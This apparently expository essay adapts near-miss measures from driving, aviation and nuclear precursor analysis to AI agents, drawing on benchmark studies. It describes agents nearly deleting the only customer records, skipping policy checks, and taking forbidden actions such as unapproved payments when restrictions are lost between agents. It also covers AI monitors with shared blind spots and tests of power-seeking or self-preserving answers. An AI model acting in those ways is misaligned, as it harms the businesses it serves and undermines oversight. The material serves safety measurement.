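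Observers train for a week, but they don't follow the definition exactly. When researchers checked serious conflicts with accurate video software, they often found that the road users would have narrowly missed each other, so they were not strictly on a collision course. The moment when braking began was also hard to detect with the software, although observers largely agreed on it. Laureshyn and Várhelyi accept that the observers have been "stretching" the rules, so a program that applied the written definition would probably produce a different count.

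### An order to climb or descend

An airliner's collision avoidance system (TCAS) determines when an emergency response is needed. It typically issues a resolution advisory when the aircraft are 15 to 35 seconds from their closest approach. It does so even if neither crew has seen the other aircraft, and the advisory counts the same whether the pilots respond smoothly, violently or not at all.

But an advisory is only a prediction that someone needs to act. An aircraft climbing quickly can trigger one in an aircraft above it, even when the climbing aircraft's pilot is about to level off as planned. Designers also limit where advisories can occur, which is why counting them made Reagan National look safer than average.

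### Unaware drivers and nervous drivers

The most serious objection to this view is that it misses drivers who do not notice the danger and so make no manoeuvre. If luck prevents the crash, no near-miss is counted, although the driver was in more danger than one who saw the problem and braked. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, found that drivers in the 100-Car study reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, all 377 drivers in near-crashes reacted, compared with 5 of the 14 in crashes.

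Some of that difference follows from the definition, since a near-crash normally requires a manoeuvre and a crash doesn't. Guo and colleagues reply that a driver's failure to react affects how an event ends, and that near-crashes can still reveal the conditions that lead to trouble. Their argument is reasonable when the condition is an icy road, but less so when it is inattention, which may both cause the conflict and prevent the driver from reacting. Drivers had looked away just beforehand in almost 80% of crashes and 65% of near-crashes.

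The proximity conflict was meant to cover unaware drivers, but the study had trouble finding them. Its forward TTC triggers fired only if the car was also braking at 0.4 g or more. Most of the other triggers relied on sharp braking, acceleration or steering, and one required the driver to press a button. A driver who drifted close to the car ahead without noticing would have set off none of these, so reviewers would have seen the event only if something else had flagged the clip.

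The opposite problem is a driver who brakes hard without needing to. *Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study* (Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard drivers braked in rear-end near-crashes with how hard they needed to brake when they first touched the pedal. The age-group averages were 0.69 to 0.76 g for peak braking, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for required braking. The paper gives the required figures in m/s², though g seems more likely, and the difference is large in either unit. This difference somewhat overstates the excess braking, because the calculation assumes that the car ahead kept its speed, when it may still have been slowing down.

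However, hard braking isn't always a sign of caution. Drivers aged 70 and over braked hardest, but they also had the least time left when they started braking. McClafferty and Walker conclude that the size of a manoeuvre is a poor guide to urgency, because drivers often overreact or underreact. The better test is the response the situation required. Judging that requires distance and speed, which the definition had seemed not to need.

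### Automated drivers and measures of surprise

An automated car can avoid emergency braking by reacting early. Suppose a child runs into the road 40 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. An automated car that starts braking after 0.2 seconds has 38 m left and needs only gentle braking of 1.3 m/s². A distracted driver who takes three seconds to react has 10 m left and needs 5 m/s², just over 0.5 g. Only the second event counts as a near-crash. This fairly reflects how the two drivers responded, but a city looking for dangerous crossings would want to know about both events.

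Automated cars can also brake unnecessarily. The word "requires" excludes such braking unless somebody behind has to brake or swerve, so a fleet operator has to look at other road users' manoeuvres as well as its own car's. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes three events, some of them simulated, in which a pedestrian or cyclist ran into a Waymo at low speed just after it had slowed to a stop in a way they may not have expected.

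Dinparastdjadid and colleagues, who work at Waymo, propose measuring that unexpectedness directly. Their software predicts where a road user will be over the next few seconds, as a spread of probabilities across possible positions, and then compares the prediction with what happens. The simplest measure is surprisal:

surprisal = −log(probability given to what happened)

Surprisal, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0.7 for an action with a predicted probability of 50% and 6.9 for one with a probability of 0.1%. It has no natural zero when positions vary continuously, so the researchers devised an alternative called residual information.

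Other measures compare an earlier prediction with a newer one about the same future moment. Bayesian surprise measures any difference between the two, so it can rise even when a driver who was probably going to turn left starts turning. The researchers' own measure, antithesis, rises only when something that had seemed unlikely becomes more likely.

The researchers tried four measures on two events from Waymo's recordings, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped abruptly during a right turn. As they had hoped, antithesis stayed at zero more of the time than Bayesian surprise did. The size of its peaks depended on how old the earlier prediction was and how far ahead it extended, but the researchers found no clear pattern in the effect of extending it further. Two hand-picked events can show that the idea works, but not how often it would flag harmless driving.

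Measuring surprise resolves several of the objections. The child who runs out is just as surprising whether the car brakes gently or hard, and an unexpected cut-in counts even if the other driver never notices. But a car that turns without warning into an empty driveway is surprising and harmless, so the measure also needs a condition such as a collision course. It can also miss dangers that have become normal. A model trained on years of traffic around Reagan National would probably have rated a helicopter passing just below a landing airplane as unsurprising.

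### Stopping a language-model agent

Suppose an agent is clearing out a company's old backups, and an engineer who happens to be watching stops it just before it deletes the only copy of the customer records. The engineer's intervention is the closest counterpart to a driver's emergency stop, and the four SHRP 2 criteria apply to it fairly well.

| Driving | Language-model agent |
|---|---|
| No crash | Nobody lost money, data or anything else of value |
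| Not planned | The intervention was not part of a test or a scheduled check |
| Evasion required | Harm would have followed if nobody had stepped in |
| Rapidity required | The action would soon have become impossible to undo |

An incident can also count as a near-miss if someone reverses the action before it does harm, as when the engineer notices the deletion an hour later and recovers the records before anyone needs them. If a customer has already suffered a loss, the deletion is a harm event, even if it is quickly repaired. An emergency rollback, in which a developer returns every user to an earlier version of a model, is harder to classify because it may interrupt thousands of conversations at once, some of which have probably already done harm.

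The Swedish technique suggests grading these events by combining the time left before an action becomes permanent with the amount at stake. Stopping a bank transfer a minute before it goes through would then rank above stopping the deletion of a test file with a second to spare.

Counting how often people press stop would repeat the mistake of counting hard braking. People also halt agents because a run is slow or expensive, or because they have changed their minds, so the log should record the reason for each interruption. A person's refusal of an agent's routine request for approval is closer to ordinary braking. An agent's last-second reversal should count as a near-miss, since a driver's swerve does, but an agent that checks the rules early and declines to act is working as intended.

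The criterion fails when nobody is watching. An agent that runs overnight can come within one command of deleting the records without anyone interrupting it. Interruptions also would not have revealed the skipped checks in the airline tasks that *PolicyGuide* examined, because those tasks ended correctly. A company that cuts supervision may even see its near-miss count fall. Interruptions per hour of supervised running would be a fairer measure than a raw total. For unsupervised runs, someone would need to read a random sample of transcripts and mark where a person should have stepped in.

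## Near-miss as a raised probability of harm

A near-miss can also be an event that raises the probability of harm above a stated threshold. Nothing has to come close to anything else, and nobody has to react. In 2002, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio turned out to have leaking nozzles and damage to the lid of its reactor vessel, along with faults that might have stopped its emergency pumps from recirculating cooling water after a leak. No accident followed, and no operator intervened at the last second. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculated that these problems had raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

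An unsupervised AI agent that nearly deletes a company's records can count as a near-miss on the same grounds.

### One scale for unlike events

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has ranked reactor events by probability for more than four decades. In 1978, a committee reviewing the agency's main study of reactor risk recommended applying the study's methods to real events. The Three Mile Island accident the following year strengthened the case, and the NRC set up the programme in response.

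These are some of its results.

| Event | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 1985: main water supply to the steam generators lost, and operators shut off the emergency supply by mistake | 10 in 1,000 |
| Davis-Besse, 2002: damaged reactor lid and other faults | 6 in 1,000 |
| Wolf Creek, 1994: operators let 9,200 gallons of coolant drain from a shut-down reactor | 3 in 1,000 |
| Waterford, 2024: transformer fire and automatic shutdown | 6 in a million |
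| South Texas 1, 2024: relief valve out of action for a year | 3 in a million (preliminary) |

Unlike any measure in metres, seconds or braking force, probability can rank a damaged lid, a draining reactor and a transformer fire, because each event's probability is the chance of the same outcome.

Probabilities can also be added up, which gives a better picture of total risk than a count of near-misses. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. A company that only counted its near-misses would give each of those two events the same weight as any of the other 72.

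The cut-off is also easier to argue about. Unlike a braking threshold of 0.5 g, a threshold of one in a million shows how much danger an analyst is willing to ignore. Anyone who thinks that threshold is too strict or too lax can propose another number.

### How an event tree produces the number

Analysts calculate these probabilities with event trees. The University of Idaho's *Event trees* describes the method as working forward from a single starting event, through the successes and failures that might follow, to a final state.

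Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. The tree first branches on whether the diesel generators work, then on whether a steam-driven pump keeps the core cool, and then on whether workers restore power in time. If those three steps fail with probabilities of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.2, the path on which all of them fail has a probability of:

0.001 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

The analyst adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage. The total is the conditional probability of core damage, meaning the probability of core damage given that this event has occurred. If one generator had been out for repair that day, the first figure might be 0.01 instead of 0.001, and this path would become ten times as likely. The NRC has a computer model of each plant, which its analysts change to match what happened in the event.

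Many faults are found before anything has tested them, as at Davis-Besse in 2002. For such a fault, the NRC calculates how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a broken pump doubles a plant's yearly probability of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Over three months, the increase is 2.5 in a million. Over one month, it is about 0.8 in a million, which is below the NRC's threshold.

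Duration can matter more than how much equipment failed. In May 2024, an operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee closed the wrong valve and disabled one of two sets of cooling pumps while the other set was out for maintenance. The plant lost the whole safety function for four minutes, until the operator reopened the valve, but the NRC put the event in its lowest risk band, below one in a million.

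### Which events qualify

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* web page, last reviewed in July 2025, gives the current cut-offs. A fault is a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. An event of either type is an "important" precursor at one in 10,000 and a "significant" precursor at one in 1,000.

The NRC makes an exception for events that shut down the reactor or otherwise test its safety systems. For these, it calculates the probability of core damage if that plant lost both its main water supply and its usual means of removing heat, and could not restore either. If that probability is above one in a million, it becomes the plant's threshold. This keeps ordinary shutdowns off the list, much as requiring a collision course keeps oncoming traffic from counting as a near-miss.

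The exception also makes the scale less uniform than it looks. The transformer fire at Waterford, in Louisiana, took 41 minutes to put out and cut the normal power supply to one set of safety equipment. It was not a precursor at 6 in a million, because Waterford's own threshold for such events is 18 in a million. The relief valve at South Texas was a precursor at only 3 in a million.

Few events qualify as precursors. American plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Reviewers ruled out 141 of them with a checklist and analysed the other 24, which yielded nine precursors. Inspectors found a tenth that had no event report. The decade's total was 74, or about seven a year, the lowest for any ten-year period since the programme began. None of the 74 was a significant precursor, and the latest remains Davis-Besse in 2002. The NRC includes significant precursors in the list of abnormal occurrences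 it reports to Congress, and according to the Federal Register (2026), no event at a commercial nuclear plant met the criteria for that list in fiscal year 2025.

The checklist means that most reported events never get a calculated probability, so the NRC still relies on judgement to decide which events get one. The results are also coarser than they appear, because the official result for seven of the ten precursors in 2024 is only the colour white, which stands for anything from 1 to 10 in a million.

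### A worked example with three safeguards

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices. A fraudulent invoice has to get past an email filter that misses 10% of fraudulent invoices, a second AI model that reviews payments and misses 5%, and the bank's fraud check, which misses 1%. If the three fail independently, the probability that the company loses money on a fraudulent invoice is the product of the miss rates of the safeguards the invoice hasn't yet passed.

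| What has happened | Calculation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudulent invoice arrives and all safeguards are in place | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| The filter has missed it | 0.05 × 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| The filter and the reviewing model have missed it | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A cut-off of 0.001 flags only the last of these. Out of a million fraudulent invoices, about 5,000 would get past both the filter and the reviewing model. The bank would stop 4,950 of them, which are the near-misses, and the other 50 would cause a loss. Lowering the cut-off to 0.0001 would also flag every invoice that got past the filter, giving nearly 100,000 near-misses and the same 50 losses.

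The calculation also shows which safeguard the company depends on most. If the bank's check is switched off while the other two still work, the probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. That exceeds the cut-off of 0.001, although a failure of the filter alone does not. A rule that counted failed safeguards would treat the two cases alike.

### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose one in every hundred invoices that fool the filter is such a good forgery that it also fools the reviewing model and the bank. Once the filter has missed an invoice, the probability of harm is then just over 0.01 instead of 0.0005, which is about 20 times as high and enough to pass the cut-off. The individual failure rates would not have revealed the problem, because the filter still misses 10% of fraudulent invoices.

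Nuclear analysts have data on such shared causes. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts, describes a plant with three diesel generators, each with a probability of about 0.027 of failing while running. If they failed independently, all three would fail about 2 times in 100,000. Shared causes, such as a maintenance mistake repeated on every generator, add about 10 in 100,000, which is most of the risk that all three fail.

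Once one generator has failed, the analyst has to allow for the possibility that the same cause has affected the others. In the NRC's example, the probability of losing all three generators through failures that involve a shared cause rises from about 1 in 9,500 to 1 in 255. Testing the other two generators and finding that they work does not lower this figure. The NRC reasons that such tests would nearly always succeed, because shared failures are rare even after a first failure, and that reducing the estimate when the tests succeed would hide a small but important risk.

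Even with decades of records, some of these figures rest on judgement. Plants with two reactors can sometimes share generators, and a preliminary review of 341 shared-cause failures found that only about 10% involved similar equipment at both reactors. Until it has better estimates, the NRC tells analysts to multiply the usual shared-cause figures by 0.1 in such cases. Its models also generally leave out shared causes that affect different systems, and as of 2024 most did not cover internal fires and floods. The NRC added earthquakes to all its models only in 2017, so the same fault could have received a higher number in 2018 than in 2016 without any change at the plant.

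AI developers would have to start with much less data, since few have published failure rates for their safeguards. A reviewing model trained on similar data to the agent it checks will probably share some of the agent's blind spots, so multiplying the failure rates of several AI monitors is likely to make the system look safer than it is.

### Log-probability margins

The probabilities a language model calculates to produce its output offer another way to estimate how likely harm was. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

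The log-probability margin compares a safe continuation with a harmful one:

margin = log(probability of safe continuation) − log(probability of harmful continuation)

Suppose a program prompts an agent to answer "keep" or "delete" for a folder, and deleting it would be harmful. If the model gives "keep" a probability of 0.6 and "delete" 0.3, the margin is ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.7. If the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, the margin is about 6.9. A margin near zero means the harmful answer was about as likely as the safe one, and a negative margin means it was more likely.

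Calculating the margin takes little extra computation, since the model computes these probabilities anyway. It works well when there are only two possible answers, but much less well for ordinary text, where many wordings can mean the same thing. For example, a model might give "Sorry" a probability of 0.45 as the first word of its reply and "I" a probability of 0.44. The margin is only 0.01, but there was no danger if both words lead to a polite refusal.

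A large margin can be equally misleading. Suppose one particular refusal has a probability of 0.001 and one particular harmful answer has a probability of 0.00001, which gives a margin of 4.6. If there are 1,000 harmful answers that differ only in wording, and each has a probability of 0.00001, the total probability of harm is 1%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in its own tests, where measuring the probability of one exact sentence missed others that gave the same dangerous instructions in a different order.

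### Rerunning the same context

In resampling, an analyst gives the model the same context many times, lets it write a full answer each time, and counts the harmful answers, however they are phrased. The answers differ because the model normally picks each token at random according to its probability.

If 3 of 1,000 reruns are harmful, the estimated probability of harm is 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06% to 0.9%. A cut-off of 0.1% would fall inside that range, so the analyst could not say with confidence whether the event had passed it.

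The probability of harm can be above zero even if none of the reruns is harmful. If the true probability is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* reruns is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, so a thousand clean reruns show only that *p* is probably below 0.3%. An analyst would need about three million clean reruns of a single event to get below the NRC's cut-off of one in a million, which would be very expensive for an agent whose task takes an hour.

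Someone also has to judge whether the answers are harmful. If an automated judge wrongly marks 0.3% of harmless answers as harmful, it will flag about 3 in 1,000 even when none are. A person can check the few flagged answers by hand, but checking the rest for missed harm takes far longer.

A cut-off also has to reflect how often the system runs. American nuclear plants report a few hundred events a year at most, while Jones and colleagues note that deployed language models answer billions of queries a day. If each query had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a billion queries a day would produce about 1,000 harmful answers. That might be acceptable for a minor harm, but it would not be for help with a weapon.

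### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate probabilities that would take too many reruns to measure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton studied how often a random input would lead a model to choose a particular token. One group of their methods searches for inputs that trigger the token, then corrects for how unusual those inputs are. If the search finds none, the estimate is likely to be zero, even if the model is dangerous.

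Their alternative fits a simple probability distribution to the model's activations (its internal numbers) just before it chooses a token, then calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. One version splits each set of activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 real examples yield a million artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts are independent, the same assumption that caused trouble with the safeguards.

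Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this assumption tends to make estimates of rare events' probabilities too high. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If half of the examples that reach each of 20 successive levels get past it, the probability of getting past all 20 is about one in a million, and the analyst can estimate it without waiting for a one-in-a-million event. They tested the method on small models with one, two and four layers, for tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

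The better method depended on how errors were scored. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better on two of the models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. For near-misses, an underestimate can mean ignoring a dangerous event and an overestimate can mean a false alarm, so a developer would need to decide which is worse before choosing a method. Both papers also deal with single tokens, but most harmful behaviour takes many tokens.

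Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied behaviour closer to what developers worry about. They start from the elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed prompt produces a particular kind of output. Most prompts have a very low elicitation probability, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. A test with 1,000 prompts gives some idea of the worst prompt in a thousand, but a system given 100,000 prompts will probably receive a worse one.

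To predict how bad that one will be, they convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

They then take the ten highest scores from the test and plot them against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. The points fall roughly on a straight line, which the researchers extend to larger numbers of prompts. The approach comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that traffic researchers also use to extrapolate from close encounters to crashes.

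In the main experiment, an AI model wrote prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the others must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

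Those figures are for the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and counted how many contained a key piece of information. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. But a few hundred samples can reveal only fairly common behaviour, which is probably easier to forecast.

They also tested whether different developer instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. On questions where the probability of the misaligned answer had stayed below 50% throughout the test, forecasts of its highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do as an agent.

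The forecasts assume that the test prompts resemble those the system will receive later, which is doubtful when people are looking for ways around its safeguards. They also cover only behaviour that someone thought to test for.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) address that second gap in a paper from last month, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They estimate the chance that the next run will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen before, building on a method from the 1950s that can also estimate how many animals belong to undiscovered species. In its simplest form, the method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 1,000 test runs include four kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 0.4%.

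Li and colleagues calculate an upper bound that remains valid however often a developer checks it, so the developer can keep testing until the bound is low enough. On records of real coding agents, this bound was tighter than those from the older method. Their method still requires someone to decide whether two failures are the same kind, and a broad definition will make new failures look rarer.

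### What to hold fixed

The main objection to the probability view is that the probability depends on what the analyst holds fixed when imagining the event again. Suppose a fraudulent invoice gets past the filter and the reviewing model, and the bank stops it. If everything is held fixed, including the bank's success, the probability of harm is zero, as it would be for every near-miss. The probability is 0.01 if only the bank's check could have gone differently, and 0.00005 if all three checks could have. With a cut-off of 0.001, the invoice counts as a near-miss only in the second case.

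The NRC settles this with its "failure memory approach". The calculation treats whatever failed in the real event as failed, and assumes that anything that worked or wasn't needed could have failed at its usual rate. The rule gives 0.01 for the invoice. It also covers rescues by people. If a worker shut down a leaking pump before it destroyed itself, the analyst includes the chance that the worker would have arrived too late.

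The rule makes sense because it does not give a plant credit for luck. It is harder to apply to a language model because nobody has agreed on a list of parts that can fail. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a contract to Sam. The address book has two Sams, and the agent picks the first without asking, which happens to be right. An analyst who reruns the same context 1,000 times may find no harm and conclude that its probability is below 0.3%. But if the names had been in the other order, the contract would have gone to the wrong person. Across many such address books, the agent would be wrong about half the time.

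The estimate also depends on where the rerun starts. Suppose an agent misreads an instruction in 1% of runs, and 20% of those misreadings end with the loss of important files. In one run, it misreads the instruction but the files survive. Rerunning from just after the misreading gives a probability of harm of 20%, while rerunning from the user's original request gives 0.2%. The failure memory approach supports using 20%, since the misreading did happen. The model's settings also affect the estimate. If developers reduce the randomness in its choice of tokens to almost nothing, nearly every rerun gives the same answer and the estimate will be close to either 0% or 100%.

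One reply is that the other views depend on the same kind of choice, but less openly. Time-to-collision (TTC) is calculated by holding each driver's speed and path fixed, which is why it misses the tailgater. Under the emergency-response view, analysts consider what would have happened without the swerve if everything else on the road had stayed the same. The probability view at least requires analysts to state their assumptions, and they can publish more than one figure if the choice makes a large difference.

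Another reply is that a ranking can be useful even if the numbers are debatable. If the NRC applies the same rule to every plant, an event at 6 in 1,000 is very probably more serious than one at 3 in a million, whatever the errors in each. This argument is persuasive for large differences, but it does not help with an event close to the cut-off, and it requires everyone to follow the same rule.

For AI agents, a reasonable way to estimate the probability of harm would be to keep the agent's mistake fixed and vary the circumstances that happened to make it harmless, such as the order of names in an address book or whether a deleted file had a backup. Those variations should come from records of real use, because an analyst who invents them can make the estimate almost as high or as low as they like.

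## Near-miss as a failed or skipped safeguard

On the safeguard view, an event that ended well is a near-miss if any safeguard failed or played no part. An analyst can apply this test without estimating probabilities. The agent that emailed a contract to the first of two Sams had a near-miss on this view because it never found out which Sam the user meant.

The best argument for this view is that people can apply it without measuring a distance, estimating a probability, or identifying an evasive action. For example, a transcript shows whether an agent looked up a booking date. If it didn't, an engineer knows what to fix, which they couldn't learn from a time-to-collision of 1.2 seconds or a 0.4% chance of harm.

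Researchers also call such an event a latent failure. The psychologist James Reason popularized the term around 1990, using it for faults, such as poor design decisions, that cause no harm until something else goes wrong. Researchers who study language-model agents use it more narrowly, for a skipped or failed safeguard that did not change the outcome this time.

### Cancelling a flight without checking the date

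*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) defines the idea in a way that a program can test. In its main example, an airline lets customers cancel for a refund within 24 hours of booking. A customer gives a reservation number and says they booked this morning. The agent could look up the reservation, but it takes the customer's word and cancels.

The run is a near-miss if the customer told the truth. The database ends up correct, and a test that compares only final states marks the run as a success. If the customer actually booked last week, the same behaviour breaks the airline's policy and the test marks the run as a failure, so it is not a near-miss.

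In another example, a patient books a clinic appointment and mentions being a Gold member, which earns a discount. Nearly every agent calculated the price without checking whether the patient was a member.

The method has five steps:

1. A tool called ToolGuard turns the airline's written policy into short programs that check each kind of change. The one for cancellations looks up the reservation and compares its date with the current time.
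2. After a run has finished, the detector finds each mutating tool call, meaning each call that changed the airline's records.
3. It runs the matching check again and notes what information the check has to look up.
4. It searches the earlier part of the transcript for a tool result that supplied this information. A list of all the customer's reservations would do as well as a look-up of the one in question, but the customer's own statement does not count.
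5. If the information is missing and the run still ended in the correct state, the detector records a near-miss.

The definition depends only on whether the agent had the information, regardless of how it used it. It would therefore not count as a near-miss a case where an agent looks up the reservation, misreads the date and gets the right result by luck.

### How often six models skipped a check

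Rabinovich and colleagues tested six models on 50 airline tasks from a corrected version of the public benchmark τ²-bench. Each model attempted every task four times, for 200 runs per model, with another language model playing the customer. Among runs with at least one mutating call, between 8% and 17% were near-misses.

GPT-5-chat had the highest near-miss rate of the six models, at 17.3%, but the lowest rate of outright policy violations, at 12.0% of its runs. The two rates showed no clear relationship across the models. A developer who looked only at violations would have judged GPT-5-chat the most careful.

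The ranking is uncertain, though, partly because the counts are small. GPT-5-chat's rate comes from 17 near-misses in 98 runs, and the 8.6% for gpt-oss-120b comes from 8 in 93. The denominator also includes failed runs, which cannot be near-misses, so failing more often can lower a model's rate. Qwen2.5-72b has the lowest rate, 8.4%, but many of the 144 runs in its denominator failed. Only about 78 of its 200 runs ended correctly, and about 12 of those, or 15%, were near-misses.

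Agents most often skipped checking a flight's status before moving a customer onto it. The researchers had added the tool for this check because the benchmark lacked one. Agents also tended to reuse the payment method on the original reservation without checking that it was still valid.

### What a poor detector does to the rate

To test the detectors, one of the paper's authors read about 400 runs, half by Claude Sonnet 4 and half by Kimi K2.5. The annotated near-miss rate was 7% for both agents. The researchers then compared two ways of searching the transcript, each with two models. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Claude Sonnet 4's runs and the second is for Kimi K2.5's.

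| Search method | Model behind it | Reported rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program written in advance | GPT-5.1-Codex | 17%, 20% | 0.41, 0.35 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Program written in advance | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7%, 7% | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Model reads the transcript | GPT-5.1-Codex | 5%, 7% | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.71, 1.00 |
| Model reads the transcript | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7%, 10% | 0.78, 0.74 | 0.78, 1.00 |

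The program that GPT-5.1-Codex wrote found every near-miss, but it often failed to detect look-ups the agent had made. It flagged about 34 near-misses in Claude Sonnet 4's runs, more than twice the 14 that were real.

In the last row, the detector reported the correct near-miss rate of 7% for Claude Sonnet 4's runs, although 22% of its flags were wrong and it missed 22% of the real near-misses. These errors cancelled out, so a correct rate is weak evidence that a detector works.

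Rabinovich and colleagues got their main results with the program that had perfect scores. Those scores are based on about 28 near-misses and one person's labels. The method also depends on ToolGuard having translated the policy correctly.

### Counting calls instead of runs

*PolicyGuide*, from August 2026, counts near-misses by call instead of by run. If an agent makes three changes in a run and skips a check before one of them, Rabinovich and colleagues count one near-miss run, while *PolicyGuide* counts one near-miss in three calls. It includes only changes that went through, in tasks that required a change and ended correctly.

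The unguarded agent's rate was 25.4% on airline tasks and 47.6% on retail tasks. Neither figure is comparable with the 8–17% from Rabinovich and colleagues, because the unit, models and benchmark version all differ.

*PolicyGuide* tests a system of the same name, which turns a company's policy into a flowchart. A second model uses the flowchart to tell the agent what to do next. The system cut the near-miss rate to 15.6% on airline tasks and 34.7% on retail tasks. The same researchers had earlier built a verifier that reads the whole conversation and passes or blocks each mutating call (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026, *PolicyGuard*). On airline tasks, agents with that verifier had a near-miss rate of 32.5%, higher than with no guard.

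PolicyGuard had a higher near-miss rate than the unguarded agent, but it protected better against simulated customers who lied about their eligibility in 20 airline tasks. These customers got a forbidden change in 20.0% of attempts with the unguarded agent, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuard may have stopped some of the worst calls, which then dropped out of the near-miss count.

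### Why the telecom rate was zero

On telecom tasks, the unguarded agent, PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide all had a near-miss rate of 0.0%. The test checked whether the agent had looked up the right customer, line or bill before changing anything, and the agents always had. Because they all passed every time, the test could not show whether one was more careful than another.

Most of the telecom policy concerns other steps the agent must take, such as diagnosing a fault before suggesting a fix, getting the customer's agreement to a price and confirming afterwards that the fix worked. Customers make many of the fixes on their own phones, for example by turning off airplane mode, so the agent makes no mutating call in some tasks.

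Two of the paper's authors therefore wrote a separate list of required steps and their order, working independently before comparing notes. They applied this list to 160 runs of each system.

| System | Correct outcome | Correct outcome and procedure | Correct outcome, broken procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 79 | 28 | 51 (65% of correct outcomes) |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 | 67 (76%) |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 | 52 (37%) |

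The unguarded agent's near-miss rate rose from zero to 65% once the test covered the procedure as well as the look-ups. The table also shows that raw counts can mislead, since PolicyGuide had 52 near-misses to the unguarded agent's 51 but completed more than three times as many tasks properly.

### When a restriction gets lost between agents

Large tasks often go to a team of agents, in which a supervisor divides the work and instructs the others. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to a user's restrictions as instructions pass between agents. The benchmark, published in August, has 600 office tasks that ask for some work and forbid other actions until the user approves them. In one task, the agents must check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch for approval without paying anyone. They have access to the payment tool, and nobody tries to trick them.

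The safeguard here is the restriction, which fails if it is missing or weaker in the instructions that reach the agent doing the work. A run is a near-miss if the restriction fails but no agent carries out a forbidden action. A language model judged whether each restriction had survived, with 96% precision and 83% recall against human labels.

For each combination of model and team structure, the paper gives the percentage of runs that lost the restriction (*L*) and the percentage with a forbidden action (*V*). It then calculates a range for the near-miss rate:

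max(0, *L* − *V*) ≤ near-miss rate ≤ *L*

The near-miss rate is lowest if all the forbidden actions happened in runs that had lost the restriction, and highest if none did. The range is narrow when forbidden actions are rare. For DeepSeek V4 Flash in the deepest hierarchy, *L* was 9.2% and *V* was 26.2%, so the near-miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 9.2%. The researchers had complete transcripts, so they could presumably have counted the near-misses directly.

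GPT-5.6 Sol's near-miss rate was at least 33.5% in every team structure and reached 63.5% in one, while forbidden actions occurred in no more than 1.5% of runs in any structure. Sol's published rates are all multiples of 0.5 percentage points, which suggests 200 runs per structure instead of the stated 600, so 1.5% is probably three runs.

Xu and colleagues also tried Sol as the supervisor of a cheaper model, GPT-5.4 Nano. In hierarchies, the mixed team lost restrictions at least as often as an all-Sol team, but forbidden actions rose from an average of 1.0% of runs to 24.9%. This is good evidence for the safeguard view, because it shows that the all-Sol team had also been losing restrictions and only the caution of the agents doing the work had prevented violations.

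The researchers also learned where to intervene from the lost restrictions, since about 92% of Sol's losses happened the first time it passed on the task. When a separate program checked each action against the user's original request, the share of Sol's runs that lost the restriction fell from 44.7% to 1.1%.

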